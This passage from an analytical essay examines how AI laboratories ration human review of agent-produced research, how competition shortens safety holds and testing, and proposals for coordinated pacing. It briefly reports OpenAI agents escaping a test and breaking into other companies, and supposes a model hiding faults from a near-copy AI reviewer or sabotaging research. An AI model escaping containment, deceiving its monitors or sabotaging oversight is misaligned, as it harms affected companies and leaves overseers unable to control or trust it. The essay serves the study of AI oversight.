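Agents raised the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work, and changes spent far longer in the queue. The size of the gain in finished work is uncertain. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase, and ruled out one larger than 12 per cent, in their August version, which covered 718 firms over a slightly shorter period. Both versions identify review as the bottleneck.

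The figures also show that waiting time can grow much more than the attention each review receives. If 36 per cent more pull requests had each received 58.5 per cent more hours of work, total review labour would have more than doubled. It rose by only 43 per cent, so the length of the active review probably measures elapsed time rather than hours of work. Dividing review labour by pull requests suggests that each one received only about 6 per cent more work than before, and each line of code about the same amount. This calculation combines separate estimates, each with its own error, but 6 per cent is still far below the 60 per cent growth in the wait.

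Reviewers at these firms did examine the changes. They wrote more comments, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams approve changes without really reviewing them, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still suspects that firms which pay for detailed analytics are more disciplined than most, and points out that bug report counts do not measure outages.

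### One company that doubled its output

A company with a strong enough incentive can let review decline. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

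There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

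When the load doubled, the reviewers had no more attention to give, so they did the same amount of careful reading as before and approved the rest without it. This didn't make review quick. In the months after the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from their first human review to a decision.

No sudden damage appeared. Engineers reversed changes no more often than before, and developers whose AI-written code had just been merged were not especially likely to submit a fix soon afterwards. He and colleagues treat these as coarse measures that miss many defects and don't capture whether the code will be hard to maintain. In research, a missed fault may take even longer to show, because a wrong conclusion doesn't cause a visible failure the way faulty code can.

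Management probably explains the difference between this company and the average firm in Chen and Stratton's data. The average firm moved labour from writing code to reviewing it. This company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which rises just as much when people approve changes without reading them.

### AI projects and AI companies

Work on open-source AI projects is closer to that of a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the comprehension audits, examined such projects at 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 per cent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

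The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80 per cent where the researchers detected no use of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower where they detected AI use, but that gap disappears when every contributor counts equally. But the number of reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent on the others.

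Reviewers probably paid less attention to each line of code. To give each line the same care, they would have to be reading nearly three times as much code as before, and the figures on working hours above make that unlikely. The drop in comments doesn't prove this by itself, because AI-written code may contain fewer of the small slips that used to attract remarks, and automatic tools may fix others before a person looks. Scrutiny was lowest for heavily automated accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter and whose human review rate fell below 30 per cent.

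People inside the leading laboratories describe the same pressure. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly 200 per cent more code than a year earlier and that the bottleneck had moved to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company sees this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, the project can become at most five times as fast, even if everything else is instantaneous. Any further gain has to come from reviewing less or reviewing faster.

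Some staff say they already read little of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said his colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. They also quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are a few quotes chosen for a paper that argues for audits, and neither company publishes figures on how much its staff understand, but they are consistent with the data from companies that do share their records.

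To give three hours to each of 2,000 results, the laboratory in the example would need 6,000 hours of review a week, or 200 reviewers instead of ten. Few laboratories could hire that many quickly, because reviewers need to know the work. In Chen and Stratton's data, according to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8 per cent of reviews. A laboratory that can't hire fast enough has to ration its reviewers' attention, hand some of the reading to machines, or produce less.

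### Sampling

The ten reviewers could read 100 of the 2,000 results properly, with three hours for each, and ignore the rest. The staff wouldn't know in advance which results the reviewers would choose, so they would have a reason to take care over all of them.

A hold makes sampling considerably more effective. If the whole week's batch stays locked until reviewers have finished the sample, they can respond to one bad result by keeping the other 1,999 locked while they investigate. If 20 of the 2,000 results share a serious fault, a random sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Without the hold, reviewers would make the same discovery after people and agents had built on the rest.

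Sampling is a poor way to catch a fault that occurs only once. A single dangerous result has a 95 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, and in AI research one such result can do harm if it changes how the company trains its next model. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for signs of risk as well as sampling at random.

The laboratory can no longer claim that a person considered each result before it took effect. People control the process that produces the results, as a factory inspector controls a production line, but not each individual result. That may be good enough for minor experiments, but it doesn't satisfy Sharkey's time condition, which he wrote for each attack rather than a random sample of them.

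### Sorting by stakes

The laboratory can instead choose to give five hours to each of the 50 most consequential results, which uses 250 of its 300 hours. The other 1,950 results share the remaining 50 hours, or about a minute and a half each.

Developers already work somewhat like this. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71 per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's purpose and design, while 14 per cent disagreed. Developers also found prioritising the most important concerns to be among the most useful strategies. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes can be merged without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

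But sorting the results takes attention too. One minute on each of 2,000 results takes 33 hours, a ninth of the week's capacity, and a minute is rarely enough to recognise a result whose importance isn't obvious. The laboratory could instead sort by type, sending every change to a training method or an agent's permissions to long review regardless of how important it looks. This is quicker and harder to manipulate, but it misses dangerous results of types that seem harmless. In the invented audit case from Bodkin and colleagues, the fault was in how a program filled in missing scores, which a sorter would probably have classed as routine.

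Sorting therefore leaves a laboratory less protected against surprises. The laboratory can recover some of that protection by reviewing a random sample of the low-stakes pile, which also shows how often the sorting goes wrong. If reviewers repeatedly find serious results there, the categories need to change.

Sorting suits a waiting period better than the other ways to ration attention. Reviewers can hold the 50 selected results for a week or longer and examine them carefully during that time. Most of the others don't need to be held, because a week's delay followed by 90 seconds of reading achieves almost nothing.

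### AI reviewers

A machine can read 2,000 results as easily as 100, so many companies use AI for part of the reading. Woodruff reports that 79.1 per cent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

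AI review tools may increase people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examined the AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, and the study compared 689 who adopted the reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each.

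Submissions rose partly because quick feedback from the AI review tool encouraged people to submit more. Contributions from people jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while contributions from automated accounts kept rising. Pull requests reviewed by the AI went through slightly faster if they came from people, but more slowly if they came from automated accounts. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who expected a heavy load may have been the most interested.

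Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who use AI for review have less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and struggling developers may be the first to try such tools. Still, it is consistent with Chan and colleagues' warning that researchers may spend the time automation saves on further AI progress, which then needs more oversight.

How much control people lose depends on the job they give the machine. If an AI reviewer clears away small errors first, a person can spend all nine minutes on the purpose and design of the experiment, and the laboratory loses very little control. One of Newman's interviewees expected this to make human review richer than it is now.

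If the AI decides which results people need to see, some results get no human deliberation. Suppose it passes 1,800 of the 2,000 and refers 200 to the reviewers. They then have an hour and a half for each, but the AI alone has decided on the other 1,800. If the reviewing model resembles the one that did the research, the two may also share blind spots, and a model hiding a fault would have to fool only a near copy of itself. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't replace human understanding without much stronger evidence that it is safe.

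Organisations disagree sharply about whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, require human review of every change. Both rules make clear who is in control. If a company instead has a machine review the work and a person approve it without reading it, the company is at level 3 on Sharkey's scale, and its records will show human approval for work that no human has examined.

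### Producing fewer results

A laboratory can give every result enough attention only by limiting output or adding reviewers. The laboratory in the example has 300 hours a week for review and needs three hours for each result, so it can review 100 results a week. It would cap output at that number and let agents start new work only as reviewers finish earlier results.

Some software projects already limit what they accept. *the final bottleneck*, an essay on AI and programming, argues that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, someone has to limit the input. It gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from untrusted users and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while. Woodruff proposes generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and having authors check their own generated code before asking anyone else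 to. Newman and colleagues also recommend moving work back to authors, for instance by requiring them to complete a round of AI review before submitting.

A laboratory can easily evade a cap on the number of results by making each result bigger. If its agents combine 20 experiments into one report, it can turn 2,000 results into 100 and give each report three hours of review, but each experiment still gets nine minutes. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The cap should therefore apply to total hours of review, based on an estimate of how long a competent person would need to review each result.

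A cap that cut 2,000 results to 100 would lose less than 95 per cent of their value, because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first. Chen and Stratton found that firms produced 36 per cent more pull requests but finished at most modestly more work, which suggests that much of the extra output has little value. A laboratory could also let agents run minor experiments freely and apply the cap only to results that change how it trains models or what its agents may do.

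Waiting for people to read results still reduces output. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton of software production over the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4 per cent. A laboratory that lets human reading set its pace would be choosing something like the lower figure, and that choice would be much harder to defend if its rivals had chosen the higher one.

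## How competition shortens waiting periods

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to hold their most consequential results for 30 days or three. If they choose the same length, each earns $100 million a year. If only one shortens its hold, it releases better models sooner and takes $40 million of business from the other. But short holds let more mistakes through, and each short hold adds ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious accident. An accident costs each laboratory $200 million, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry. Each short hold therefore costs each laboratory an average of $20 million a year.

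With these invented numbers, the laboratories earn the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

| | B holds for 30 days | B holds for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds for 30 days** | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 120 |
| **A holds for 3 days** | A 120, B 40 | A 60, B 60 |

A and B both prefer two long holds to two short ones. But A earns more with a short hold whatever B does. It earns 120 instead of 100 if B's hold is long, and 60 instead of 40 if B's hold is short. The same is true for B, so both choose short holds and earn 60 each instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the same term for the position of the real laboratories. Staff at several of them had signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" stops any company from slowing down alone.

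A laboratory benefits from shortening its hold when the business it gains (g) is greater than its own expected loss from the extra accidents (a). Here g is 40 and a is 20, so shortening the hold benefits the laboratory. It ignores the other 20 that its rival loses because of the shorter hold.

### When long holds survive

A laboratory with a large lead has little reason to shorten its hold on a single result. If it is six months ahead, it will still be first with a 30-day hold, and its rival can't catch up by holding for 27 fewer days, so g is close to zero for both. But over a chain of seven results that each build on the last, the 27-day difference adds up to 189 days, which is longer than the lead.

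Fear of accidents can also be enough to keep a laboratory from shortening its hold. If an accident cost each laboratory $500 million instead of $200 million, a would rise to 50, and each would keep the long hold even if the other didn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) prove a similar result for two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once either firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the equilibria where firms respond only to the current state of the race, they race if the risk is low, and the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

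*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, that firms will race however large the catastrophe is, because the shared loss cancels out when a firm compares its options. For example, a firm that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader can reduce it by pausing. Which model fits depends on the kind of accident. A laboratory can lower the chance that its own agents break into another company's computers, but it may be unable to prevent a disaster that its rival is about to cause.

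Customers could also reward caution. If they moved $25 million of business to whichever laboratory had the longer hold, g would fall from 40 to 15 and shortening the hold would no longer be profitable. But customers would need to know how long the holds were, and they normally cannot see a company's internal waiting periods.

Visibility matters to rivals for another reason. Laboratories compete for years, so A can keep a long hold for as long as B does and threaten to shorten it permanently if B cheats. B then compares 100 in every period with 120 until A finds out and 60 afterwards. If B values each quarter's earnings at a fraction d of the previous quarter's, and A finds out after k quarters, B keeps its long hold as long as

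d^k ≥ 1/3.

With d at 0.7, the threat works if A discovers the cheating within three quarters but fails if discovery takes four. Fudenberg and Koh find the same thing in their richer model, where a firm that can hide what it has built for longer can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e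 if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If they know everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to 1. A leader with Δ = 0.3 and full enmity therefore takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40 per cent. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster before anybody knows who is ahead:

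| Teams and enmity | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A hold makes development safer but slower, so it is the kind of precaution that the variable s measures. Teams cut these precautions when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues expect this to happen through a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until none can gain by cutting further.

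Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it helps firms restrain each other. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once. They have no later chance to punish a rival for cheating, so learning that it is close can only frighten them into taking fewer precautions. Real laboratories can punish cheating later, but they can be frightened too. It would probably help them most to see how long their rivals hold results without seeing the results themselves.

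Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competitive incentives speed up AI development. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, but would last 69 months if they shared a common limit on the computing they devote to research. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way to it.

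Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest for first place. That conclusion is partly built into the model, because he takes the 18 months from another group's scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories choose to race that fast. Still, in the model, impatience and ignoring other people's risk are not enough to explain such a race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger, by 0.083. A laboratory driven only by impatience and disregard for other people's risk would accept the extra month if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0075.

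### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game for at least five rounds. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development earned the player more immediately and moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but every unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

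People often chose unsafe development, and did so no less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. In the analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The effect in the paper's title, that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, was weaker. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

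The researchers had planned to test the effects of risk level and risk appetite, found neither, and then looked for other patterns, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it. The game was also not a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses it with AI models as players, each player earned 2 points in a round when both were unsafe and only 1 when both were safe, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. A laboratory that takes risks also endangers others. Still, players who saw the other take a shortcut tended to take one too, as one would expect if holds shrink by a ratchet.

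### Exceptions that become the rule

Holds can shrink without anyone deciding to abandon them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with seals that its engineers knew could be damaged in flight. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives a more general account, in which pressure to save money and effort gradually moves an organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises his view that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator can always find a broken rule after an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the gradual move towards the limit in a computer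 simulation of an organisation under pressure to perform better.

In a laboratory, waiting periods could start to shorten through the exemption for urgent results. For example, a team with a launch on Friday asks to skip the last week of its waiting period. The manager agrees and nothing bad happens, so the next team asks for the same and cites the precedent.

Skipping the hold a few times without harm is weak evidence that skipping it is safe. If doing so causes serious trouble one time in 50, there is a 67 per cent chance that the first 20 exceptions will all pass without incident. Staff can then cite 20 good outcomes, although the risk has not changed. Competition also gives managers a reason to shorten the hold at each review, since a rival is almost always about to release something. If they shorten a 30-day hold by a tenth each time, it will be under three days after 22 reviews, though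 no single cut will have looked reckless.

### Safety testing at OpenAI

The clearest reported case of a shrinking wait is the time OpenAI allows for testing its models before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut it from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the account to eight staff members and outside testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week. One current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

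OpenAI said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It has a point that fewer days need not mean less testing. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what took people weeks in 2023, and GPT-4 was a bigger step than many of the models that followed it. OpenAI also says it gives outside testers early versions of its models, so they can start some of their work before the final testing period. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Testers with a week would have missed them unless they had become much faster.

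The complaint has since spread beyond one company. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had days for testing when they used to have weeks, and that they often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, which limited how many tests they could run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) does not give the number of testers or the names of the companies. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. That makes them reluctant to complain in public, so the accounts may understate the problem.

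Frequent releases make long tests harder to fit in. The median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023, according to one tracker (R&D World, 2026). At the 2026 pace, a laboratory that spent six months testing a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would release three others before the tests ended.

### Promises with exits

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", and Fortune (2025) reported that the new version dropped this limit. The framework now also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI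 must confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A promise that depends on what rivals do can be useful. In the two-laboratory game, A's promise to hold only while B holds gives B a reason to keep its own hold. For that to work, A must respond to what B has actually done. But under OpenAI's clause, the company that would benefit from lower requirements also judges whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. And if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen everyone's requirements at once.

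In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if its models reached certain abilities before its safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Version 3.0 of its policy requires a report on risks every three to six months. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must also publish a discussion of those risks within 30 days. Outsiders get this information while people are already using the model, so these requirements don't give anyone time to think beforehand.

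Anthropic's compliance with the 30-day deadline was in doubt almost immediately. The company put Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February and published its discussion of the risks on 7 April, 42 days later. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an AI safety forum, finds it unclear whether this broke the rule, because the 30 days start when the company decides that the model is covered, and the policy doesn't say when it has to decide. The company can therefore delay publication without changing the rule. The post makes a stronger case that Anthropic broke a separate rule by giving the model to its first outside partners weeks before publishing anything. Its author considers most of this nitpicking, apart from what it suggests about the company's ability to follow a checklist.

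### Government review

A White House executive order of June 2026 requests that developers let the government examine certain powerful models before other trusted partners receive them. R&D World reports that the order sets the period at "up to 30 days", down from 90. The cut is weaker evidence of erosion than it appears, because the arrangement is voluntary and the report doesn't indicate that anyone had ever waited the 90 days. The words "up to" matter more than the number because they set a maximum, so a developer that gives the government two days would still comply.

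OpenAI proposed a stricter-sounding arrangement in the same week. Its blueprint for a federal law would make companies submit their models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center didn't finish in time. Because release is the default when time runs out, this is weaker than level 4 on Sharkey's scale, where the person at least has a veto. Khan also notes that the requirement would bind only as far as the center could keep up with every new model, so a center with too few staff would delay nobody. About a week later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. The two companies compete with each other but asked for very different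 rules, so competition doesn't determine what a company will support.

### Drug review deadlines

Drug regulation provides decades of data on how deadlines affect reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and in return set deadlines for its reviews. The FDA had six months to review priority drugs and twelve to review others, which Congress later cut to ten. It had to decide 90% of applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

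Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems afterwards. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed this up with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), and showed that approvals piled up at the deadline. For priority drugs, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline made the same move, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

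They then compared 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of safety warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that the rush cut short the final stage of deliberation, when reviewers work out warnings and plans for managing risk.

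The safety finding is much less certain than the timing finding. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the 2008 figures, and one of its officials pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). That would leave only a small and perhaps unusual group of drugs to compare them with. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the 2012 data (*Time Enough for Safety*). When they corrected these and accounted for other differences between the drugs, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

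The drug data show that a deadline changes when reviewers approve drugs, but it remains uncertain whether it leads them to approve worse ones. The FDA's deadline was also milder than the one in OpenAI's blueprint. If the agency missed it, it risked its budget, but the drug stayed off the market until someone approved it.

### Restraint in the middle of the race

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. Axios reported in its article on the prisoner's dilemma that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its newest model, Astra. Axios wrote that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model down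 specifically because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

OpenAI paused even though its competitors didn't, which put it at a real disadvantage. But it always said it would eventually release Astra, and it has since done so. The pause also came after the harm, whereas a hold is meant to come before it. In the game's terms, OpenAI learned from the break-in that *a* was larger than it had assumed. That lesson may fade with the memory of the break-in, much as safe landings reassured NASA.

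Anthropic showed more foresight with Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and, in April, gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. R&D World counts about 50 partners, which used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release while laboratories were releasing new models every few weeks.

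OpenAI responded by restricting its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved partners and limiting access to a life sciences model, even though in the game it should have taken the customers that Anthropic turned away. Both companies had reason to fear what criminals would do with such tools and what governments would do to a company that supplied them. This is the shared fear of accidents that makes long holds stable.

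Restricting sales did little to slow Anthropic's research because its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. The only wait that applied to them was the 24-hour window before internal use. No law required this window, and Anthropic adopted it in the same month that it softened its promise to pause.

Senior people have also begun to ask for limits on their own companies. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for laboratories to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that over the same holiday weekend OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its research. Statements like Pachocki's require little of a company until somebody acts on them, but they make it harder for the company to argue later that no limit was needed.

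### Which holds last

Companies have weakened their promises to stop, and people who test models before public release report having less time. But companies have also added restrictions on who may use a dangerous model, and Anthropic has added a check before staff may use a new one. The evidence for the added measures is firmer in one respect, because the companies announced them themselves, while the evidence for shorter testing times comes mostly from anonymous accounts. However, companies have more reason to announce new safeguards than to disclose that they cut a test short, so public information probably makes the overall picture look better than it is.

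The size of g explains much of the pattern. A 24-hour check takes up about 2 per cent of the 49 days between major releases, while a 30-day check would take up 61 per cent. A company that keeps a model from the public loses sales but can still use the model for research. Pausing after a break-in is easier than pausing before one, because everybody can see why the pause is necessary and rivals can't easily present it as weakness.

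A month-long hold on a promising training method slows the research that keeps a laboratory competitive. Customers never see the hold, and no accident has yet happened to justify it. The restraint that laboratories showed in 2026 included no holds of this kind, although the argument for holding research results depends most on them. A single company can probably maintain a short check before internal use and restrict access to its most dangerous models. It is unlikely to continue month-long holds on its best ideas unless it knows that its rivals are waiting too.

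## Waiting periods that bind every competitor

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking for a way to slow down together. The signatories said that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. They did not call for an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

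*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the open letter's signatory list from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

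The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter did not go far enough and accused it of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. The milder wording leaves open how long a wait should last, what would trigger it and who would end it.

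In the game between two laboratories, a common rule that made both hold results for 30 days would leave each with $100 million a year instead of $60 million. But such a rule has to cover every serious competitor, and somebody has to be able to catch a laboratory that breaks it.

### The nine-month rule

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed answer to it, *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which writes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, spent less than a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. It offers four options for the US government to enforce and would start with the simplest.

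| Option | What it restricts | When the restriction ends | If people are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work on making the best models more capable | When the government has a better rule in place | The pause continues |
| Computing limits | Computing power spent on improving models, to about 5% | No set date; officials adjust the percentages | Research continues at the reduced rate |
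| Age limit | Use of a model for AI research until nine months after its training | Automatically, on a date | The model goes into research use anyway |
| Risk limit | Any operations that outside assessors consider too dangerous | When the assessors' estimate is low enough | The work has to stay stopped |

Under the age limit, a model that finished training on 1 January could not write training code, design experiments or interpret results for AI research until 1 October. The company could sell it to customers in the meantime. Auditors with access to the company's systems would check what its models were being used for. The nine-month limit is a best guess, and the government could change it.

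This wait differs from a hold on individual results because each experiment can start as soon as the last one ends. Agents running on an older model could finish a chain of 20 one-day experiments in 20 days, where week-long holds would stretch it to 160. But the older model would be less capable. METR's time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model manages tasks of about five hours when the newest manages tasks of 27 hours. Reviewers would have smaller pieces of work to check, though possibly just as many of them. People would get nine months to think about a new model, but no extra time to think about a training method that an older model had invented.

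The AI Futures Project expects the rule to delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage research and train their successors to share their own aims. In its model, the age limit allows faster progress than the computing limits at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. This is because the rule adds nine months to each generation, which is a larger proportional delay when generations are short. If a model needs 12 months of work to help produce the next, the rule lengthens the cycle to 21 months, less than twice as long. If it needs only one month, the cycle becomes ten times as long. Overall progress would slow by less than this, since people and older models keep working during the nine months. The rule still has the most effect if self-improvement is fast, so people who doubt that it will be can support the rule and expect to give up little.

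The public would usually be using a model before its maker could use it for research. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's 24-hour window, when too few people used the model to expose its faults. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post feared that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on how models behave. That worry is fair for AI research itself, because nobody would see a new model doing this work until the nine months were over. For other uses, customers would provide the feedback, but they would also be harmed by the faults they found.

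### Research use and safety exemptions

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research. Some uses would be hard to classify, such as when an engineer asks the model to repair a data-transfer program that both the billing department and the training team use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction "with some iteration", which is plausible for typical cases. But a company with thousands of agents will have many borderline cases, and an incentive to say that none of them are AI research.

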